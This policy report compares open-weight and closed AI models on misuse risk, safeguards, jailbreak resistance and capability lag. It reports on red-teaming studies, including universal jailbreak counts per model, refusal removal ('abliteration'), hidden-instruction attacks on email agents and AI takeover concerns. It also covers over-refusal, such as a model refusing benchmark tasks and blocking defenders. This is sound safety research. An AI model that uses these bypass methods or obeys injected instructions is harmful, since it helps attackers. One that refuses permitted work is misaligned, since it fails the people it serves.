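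Supporters of open models are trying to improve how they share what they find. NVIDIA and others founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to build open security tools. In August the Linux Foundation asked for comments on guidelines that alliance members had helped draft, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Under the proposal, organisations would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn those affected and publish advice. This would mainly help organisations that want to run open models safely, such as hospitals.

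Tse and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion from this, even though some of them work for Z.AI, which sells open-weight models. They want developers of open models to act on warning signs at lower capability levels than developers of closed models do, because open-model developers can't rely on safeguards after release. But they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of humans losing control of AI.

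The case also depends on defenders gaining at least as much from a release as attackers do. Brookings points out that the guardrails on closed models can stop people from finding and patching security holes, which is why Hugging Face turned to an open model after the July attack. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes how the security company Aisle ran many smaller open models in parallel to look for flaws, like "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". If that works well, defenders can do a lot without the weights of the best models. But attackers can run the same search, and they need to find only one unpatched hole.

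A closed developer could instead give trusted defenders a version with fewer guardrails. That would keep the weights private and still help many of the people the signatories are worried about. But the developer would decide who counts as a defender, and a small company under attack might not have time to apply.

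## The case for judging each release by what it adds

Some researchers would judge each release by what the model can do and how much it adds to what attackers already have, rather than starting with whether it is open or closed. Letting people download a model that only writes passable poetry is harmless. A model that can guide an amateur through making a virus is dangerous even if a company tries to restrict access to it.

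*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method, adapted from computer security, for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Many of the paper's 25 authors were at universities, but some were at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, and one was Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

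### A cyber example in six steps

One of their own examples is software that searches programs for security holes automatically.

The analyst first specifies who would attack, how, and with what resources. Here individual hackers, small groups or government teams would use an open model to find security holes to exploit. Zhang argues that evaluators often skip this step or do it vaguely, and suggests describing an attacker by six attributes, including technical skill, money and available time. If a model fails to help a novice in a test, that is little evidence of what a government team could do with it. Tse and colleagues point out that one type of attacker can also help another, because a professional team can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

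The next step is to assess the risk that already exists without open models. Attackers need only one hole to get in, and they have long had fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.

The third step is to list the existing defences. Defenders can run the same search tools on their own software and fix what they find. They build their systems in layers, so that one hole doesn't expose everything, and many companies pay outsiders who report holes.

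The analyst then estimates the added risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find security holes automatically. They also compared open models with closed ones. The operator of a closed service can watch for misuse, but may not be able to tell a criminal's request from an honest one, because defenders look for security holes too. That makes the advantage of closed models smaller here than it might seem.

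The fifth step is to ask how hard any new risk would be to defend against. Defenders could use language models to make fuzzers test more of a program, and Google already used the models to explain what a suspicious file does.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't shift the balance dramatically towards attackers. On those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk to be low.

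The assumptions look shakier now. Zhang cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts. Defenders had better access to Mythos only because it was closed. If a company published the weights of an equally good model, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. K3 wasn't that good at hacking, according to the British and American institutes, so the 2024 verdict might still hold for K3 but not for its successor.

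The same method leads to a very different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. A closed service can block these requests. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found considerable marginal risk and no foreseeable good defence. Developers of open models lose control in both cases, but the loss matters far more for the images than it did for the security holes of 2024.

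Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their method and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had made things worse, though this doesn't mean the models were safe. They also admit that their method can't cover dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't determine how much added risk the benefits of a release would justify.

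### How small increases add up

The main objection, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that total risk can grow substantially over successive releases even if the marginal risk of each looks acceptable.

Suppose that some type of cyberattack costs a country $100 million a year. Regulators let a developer publish a model if it raises the expected cost by no more than 10% over the level after the previous release. Five developers each use the full allowance:

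| Release | Cost added by this release | Expected yearly cost | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.0 million | $110.0 million | 10% |
| Second | $11.0 million | $121.0 million | 21% |
| Third | $12.1 million | $133.1 million | 33% |
| Fourth | $13.3 million | $146.4 million | 46% |
| Fifth | $14.6 million | $161.1 million | 61% |

The fifth developer can truthfully say that its model raised the country's losses by only 10%, but those losses are now 61% higher than at the start (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

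Part of the trouble comes from measuring added risk as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of $10 million per release would have stopped the second model in the table. But five models that each added $10 million would still bring the cost to $150 million, so an absolute limit on each release slows the increase without stopping it.

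Real risks don't have to grow this way. The second model adds no risk if it gives attackers nothing that the first didn't, and better defences can lower the total risk between releases.

Closed models have the same problem. Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Each company could then be reckless partly because it expects the others to be. OpenAI also compared its open model gpt-oss with existing models before publishing it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised this comparison for relying on "a moving target".

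The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls the idea of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. But that laboratory would fail a marginal-risk test too, since its 1% adds to the risk from other laboratories. A developer can use marginal risk as an excuse only when attackers could cause the same harm with somebody else's model. This is often true of misuse but much less true of accidents, because every new system can go wrong by itself.

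### A fixed baseline

One possible fix is to compare every release with the same point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent in their policies about which baseline they meant. In the invented example, regulators could forbid any release that raises the cost to more than 25% above the original $100 million, which would allow the first two models but not the third.

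*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how researchers might measure risk this way. For scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small firms, it estimates the risk if nobody makes significant use of AI and the risk if all the attackers use it fully. The difference is what AI as a whole adds, so a regulator can't tell from it how much of the increase came from any one model.

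A fixed baseline can also treat developers unfairly. The third developer in the example has to keep its model private because it would add $12.1 million, while the first two, which together added $21 million, continue as before. If those two models are open and the third is no better, holding it back protects nobody. So a regulator needs both the moving baseline, to see whether a release would make things worse, and the fixed one, to see whether the total has become too high.

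If models that nobody can withdraw have already made the total risk too high, only better defences can lower it, and refusing new models won't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is strict about avoiding this situation, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases against earlier open releases.

### Three proposals for deciding what to release

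In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues base the scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that equals them would go through standardised tests. A model well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry.

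This baseline also moves, so K3 will move towards the lightest treatment as closed models improve, even though it will be just as useful to a criminal. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with a separate classification by risk. Developers could publish "green" models in full, but would have to release "yellow" ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold back "red" ones that cross a line such as enabling a biological attack. The acceptable level of risk also depends on how well society could cope, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later.

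Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access through a service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues accept that risk can accumulate, and they want developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold, which leaves the review to companies that want to publish.

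In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should have to show credible evidence that they can reduce a model's risks effectively before they open it. The conditions would get stricter as models become more capable, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. At present, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another can publish a similar one with hardly any testing. Meta, for example, released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety policy.

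This burden of proof may be impossible to meet for the most capable models. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced governments develop weapons of mass destruction. A strict reading of selective openness would keep such a model's weights private indefinitely, while a looser one would require agreement on how much doubt is acceptable.

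Dario Amodei proposes mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. Unlike the other two proposals, his would apply equally to closed models and have the force of law, so a developer could not skip the tests just because its competitors did. Lawmakers would still have to choose a baseline and a pass mark, and the pass mark could differ for open and closed models. Tse and colleagues, for example, want a lower threshold for open models. Applying the same tests to all models could therefore still lead to a rule that lets a company sell access to a model but not publish it.

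Tests could also be part of a deal for more openness. The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting this exemption to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

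### Waiting for a warning

Under these proposals, people would act before a disaster. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that acting this early is worth the fight. He thinks open models probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he is neutral about restricting them now.

He worries most about AI taking control from humans, and thinks open models add little to that danger. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead, so if companies learn to make those safe, they will have that long to warn everyone before open models catch up. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but expects governments to ban the models long before hacking brings down the internet.

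Biological attacks scare him more. But the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first few deaths will be enough to make governments act. Supporters of open models are strong and convinced they are right, so fighting them now would use up political capital that safety advocates need for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning. He also thinks the supporters have a point, since only open weights let people truly own the AI they use.

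Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between the release of the mildly helpful model and the extremely helpful one. Also, a ban after the first attack would stop future releases but would not remove copies of the model the attacker used, or of any stronger model published before the ban. His approach works only if the models already available when that warning comes can't cause a catastrophe.

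### What American policy covers

American policy treats openness as a reason to exempt a model from government vetting. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told the leading companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory system would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

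A voluntary programme could hardly have made Moonshot submit K3 to the US government for testing. The government can still test an open model without the developer's cooperation once the weights are public. But if it finds a dangerous ability then, it can warn defenders but is too late to stop the release.

Congress has been more interested in promoting American open models. On 1 September it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bill, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. It will lapse unless it is enacted before the new Congress meets in January.

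Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. With an open model, the government would have to use that power before the developer published the weights.

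## How well safeguards hold on closed and open models

The argument that closed models are safer depends on their safeguards working. Researchers tested closed and open models in 2026 and found large differences between developers, so it is easy to mistake one company's carelessness for an effect of openness.

### What survives a download

The operator of a closed service can combine several safeguards, the best known being refusal training and filters, so that one catches what another misses. The operator can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and may notice that the model is about to help with something harmful even if the answer is disguised. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend reading this reasoning and using small classifiers that watch the model's internal activity, which they think are often harder to fool than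 a filter that only reads text. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, to respond differently to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Someone who downloads a model gets only the protections that training put into the weights. A hospital that runs its own copy can add its own filters, and companies publish tools for this. For example, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

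A criminal who uses an open model will run it without filters. He can also remove its refusals, which people call "abliteration", or download a copy with the refusals already removed. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The 8,000 results don't measure how many people use these models to do harm, and many users are probably just tired of being refused. But with so many available, an attacker often doesn't need the skill to remove the safeguards himself. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data.

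Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite showed that this can get around the safeguards on closed models too. The company can at least check customers' training data or stop offering the service.

### GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. The tests covered offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. It refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

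An attacker would clearly find GLM-5.2 more convenient than Opus 4.7, but the difference comes largely from the two companies' choices about their models. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more and still published the weights, just as Anthropic could sell a closed model that refuses nothing. Openness explains part of the gap, because if Opus 4.7's weights were public, anyone could run it without Anthropic's filters.

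The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in a way that separates the weights from the service. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its service. They left the refusal training intact. Their results were more mixed than SaferAI's:

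- On 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most of the time, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- On ten tasks that required it to turn a known security hole into a working attack, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

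The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two evaluations. A request for a working attack is harder to judge than one from someone who announces a crime, because people who test their own systems also ask for working attacks. GLM-5.2 seems to rely heavily on users' stated purpose, which is a weak protection against anyone who lies.

Refusing everything also blocks legitimate work. If Opus 4.7 won't finish a cyber benchmark, it will presumably also refuse to help some people fix their own software, as other Claude models did with Hugging Face's investigators in July. A refusal rate therefore measures caution, and the highest possible rate would not be the best result.

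Other open models refuse far more than GLM-5.2. *aiXamine* (2026) tested how well models resist three kinds of jailbreak and scored them out of 100. Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored just over 99, slightly above Claude 4.5 at 98.5 and far above Google's closed Gemini 3 at 70.4. OpenAI's larger open-weight model scored 91.9, slightly above its closed GPT-5 at 90.2. These models are no longer the newest, and the tests covered only attacks made through prompts. The results still show that an open model can refuse as reliably as a closed one if nobody has altered it.

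On average, though, open models do worse. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found them 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He attributes progress on safeguards to engineering work rather than to models becoming more capable. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

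Openness might weaken safeguards indirectly, because a developer who expects people to strip out the refusals soon after release has less reason to spend a year improving them. Z.ai did take more care with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security holes. As part of a staged release, the company set aside two weeks in August to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By comparison, Timm and colleagues think the best safeguards on closed models took more than a year to develop.

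Companies that run open models have more incentive to keep safeguards that protect the user. An agent that reads email can come across a message with hidden instructions and follow them instead of the user's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this sort on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When the evaluators used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Because of the companies' incentive, this protection is likely to remain after GLM-5.2 is downloaded, unlike refusals.

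### Universal jailbreaks in closed models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested the closed flagship models of four American companies. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one each time. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and ran 1,000 random combinations of them, plus 500 combinations that an experienced tester had put together.

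| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would need to spend about $24 to find a combination that worked on the model for cyberattacks alone. Costs would differ for people without those tools, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

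It's harder to tell how severe these failures were. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer gave relevant and specific help with the harmful request, but it didn't check whether the instructions were correct or would have made an attack more likely to succeed. The counts are also probably too low. When people checked 600 of the results from FAR.AI's test sets, they found that its automated graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes.

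The zeros for Claude and GPT do not mean that these models are secure, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. Others have broken GPT-5.6 Sol with a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Davies reported that AISI had jailbroken every model it tested. Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write its report too. FAR.AI tests models for many of the developers before release, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks, though it reported poor results for two of them.

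Some closed models, such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are easy to misuse. The security company F5 Labs (2026) publishes a monthly index of how well models withstand attacks. It gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 in July and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest on its list, in August. By this measure, the two models withstood attacks about equally well, at least when GLM-5.2's weights were unaltered.

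An attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok next. FAR.AI therefore argues that public safety depends largely on the capable models with the weakest safeguards. This limits how much Anthropic's safeguards can protect the public. It also reduces the added risk of publishing an open model as capable as Grok 4.5, because attackers already have an easy alternative. But attackers could still use the open model even if xAI later fixed Grok's safeguards.

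### How fast companies repair them

So the advantage of a closed model depends a lot on whether its developer makes the repairs. FAR.AI sent the companies its full findings before it published the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide on their own timelines and don't guarantee that they will act. There is little public evidence on how long such repairs usually take, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect reports of jailbreaks and publish how long each developer takes to fix them.

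Rich Barton-Cooper's own experience with xAI was worse. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for outsiders to report security flaws, and says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected researchers to find jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreements cover even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, so participants need permission to say publicly how quickly it fixed one.

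Comparing successive Grok models gives some indirect evidence of how a closed developer's safeguards change. Timm and colleagues' expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other area Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. F5 Labs' scores, where higher is better, were even more erratic. Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August, Grok 4.5 then scored 45.20, and Grok 4.7 later scored 93.31 on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The first jump could mean that xAI repaired Grok 4.3 within weeks or that F5 Labs changed its tests. If the later scores are roughly right, a closed developer can improve its safeguards a lot within a few months, but can also weaken them with a new release.

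Other developers made steadier progress. Davies described models for which the time AISI needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. The improvement also depends on the type of harm, since getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Anthropic introduced classifiers against universal jailbreaks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. OpenAI says, based on its own tests and those of outsiders it worked with, that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

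Government pressure seems to help. In June, a US government order over an alleged cyber jailbreak led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. Anthropic then opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of the model without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons remains far more restrictive, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

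The developers of open models aren't necessarily more responsive. Mindgard needed a week to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported the case. FAR.AI found that a single fixed piece of text could get DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, to answer many different harmful requests. According to its *Security Stress Test*, once people share a text like that, anyone can keep using it on existing copies indefinitely. A closed company that is slow to respond to a jailbreak can still act on it later.

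### Misuse that companies caught

A jailbreak that works in a test may still fail in a real attack, because a company that monitors its service may catch the attacker.

Anthropic has disclosed two important cases. In 2025 it reported disrupting what it called the "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", which Timm and colleagues cite as a case of a state using a model for cyberattacks. In 2026, as mentioned earlier, it disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

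Like OpenAI's action against government hackers, both cases are better evidence of detection than of prevention. In the espionage case, Anthropic's safeguards didn't keep the hackers from using Claude, and the campaign was already running when Anthropic stopped it. Cutting them off probably slowed them down. Detection may have been more valuable in the biological case if Anthropic noticed the users early, because building a weapon takes many steps beyond those a chatbot can help with, and the authorities can investigate in the meantime. But "could support" doesn't establish that these people wanted a weapon, and some of them may have been doing legitimate research that looked suspicious.

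We also can't tell from the two cases what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it has no record of the people who misused Claude without anyone noticing. If it reported twice as many cases next year, the cause might be more misuse, better monitoring or a greater willingness to publish.

Some misuse probably gets through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models so that they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. The group would be unlikely to teach this if the companies always caught its members immediately. Nobody can make even a partial count of misuse on private copies of open models.

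### Removing knowledge before training

If people can always remove refusals, a developer who wants to publish weights has to make sure the model contains little dangerous knowledge. The most promising way is to filter the training data, because knowledge is difficult to remove after training. An attacker who strips the refusals from a filtered model would still have to train it on the missing biology, which requires suitable data and some expertise.

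*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study led by Kyle O'Brien, filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data in several stages. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model and significantly reduced what the model knew about dangerous biology. Work of this kind has also made it harder to teach open models harmful behaviour from a few examples. However, the filter removed many harmless documents, including some useful text. O'Brien also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper, which does include less encouraging results. OpenAI researchers found that one version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues think the details of the method may matter a lot, but the attempts are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered.

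A developer may also discover a filtering mistake only after a months-long training run, and then has to decide whether to start again. Dangerous text appears in many languages, and filters make more mistakes in some than in others. A larger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, though researchers don't yet know how much of a problem this will be. A filtered model can still read a dangerous paper that the user gives it, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

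Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how the model would perform if someone deliberately fine-tuned it for harm. This is the right thing to test for an open model, since attackers can modify the published version. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but the company still published the model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had scored about as well, so the added risk looked small.

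Those results show what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025. Anyone with a copy can keep trying with better methods and more data, so the worst case may be worse than the one OpenAI measured. A written test also doesn't measure whether someone could do the work in a laboratory.

Other researchers try to make the weights resist tampering, for example with training methods that make harmful fine-tuning slower or less effective. Casper and colleagues expect that such methods can at best make tampering very laborious. This would stop many amateurs if each had to do the work alone. But people share altered copies, so the protection has to hold against the most capable person willing to upload one.

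Filtering suits biology better than hacking because developers give up less. Knowledge about making viruses more dangerous is a fairly specialised part of science, and a model can write software or summarise contracts without it. Some vaccine researchers would lose a useful assistant, though a company could keep an unfiltered model on its servers for them. In computer security, the dangerous knowledge is mixed up with knowledge that almost every customer wants. To fix a security hole, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model that learns to find mistakes in code also learns a good deal about attacking it. Removing all the text that teaches this would probably produce a bad programming assistant.

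Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. Their summary of the research suggests that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for very narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. A company that publishes a model with strong cyber skills therefore can't count on any safeguard inside the weights to keep criminals from using it, and has to hope that defenders have already fixed most of the security holes the model could find.

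## How long closure delays the spread of a capability, and whom that helps

Defenders can fix those holes in advance only if they get a strong model before attackers do. Keeping a model's weights private gives them that chance until an open model becomes equally capable, so a half-year lag would give them half a year.

### AISI's comparison of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models hack. It tested the two open-weight models that looked strongest at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, it looked for a closed model that had done about equally well and counted the months between the two release dates.

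The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as breaking into a website, defeating weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suited to technical people who know little about security, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners and eight to experts with at least ten years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

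AISI also tested the models on simulated networks (cyber ranges). The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline figure, a lag of four to seven months, therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

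AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated companies have no security staff or alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended bank.

The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

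AISI warned that its results cover only cyber capabilities and don't support conclusions about other fields. This matters most for biology, where people make the strongest case for keeping models closed. The lag there might be quite different, partly because developers of open models can filter dangerous biology out of the training data and still have a useful model.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

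Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one index of general capability. On that index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Other estimates of the lag are longer, including CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 (the latter reported in Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and an estimate by the research firm Lyptus (reported in The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for hacking. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

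| Who estimated it | Open models | Field | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models as a group | Cyber | 5.7 months |
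| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch disagree less than their headline figures suggest. On AISI's narrow tasks the lag was four or five months, close to Epoch's general figure. The seven-month lag comes from the simulated network, where a model has to keep a plan going for many hours. Open models seem to be further behind at this than at short tasks, though AISI's evidence comes from only two open models.

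The subject tested doesn't consistently explain the rest of the variation in the estimated lag. Epoch's two figures show open models lagging more in hacking than in general, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, and sometimes the test questions themselves end up in the training data. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests might overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts, whose copies of an open model may perform worse than the original.

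### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was the first model to take over the whole network in The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack simulation. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, succeeded in six of ten.

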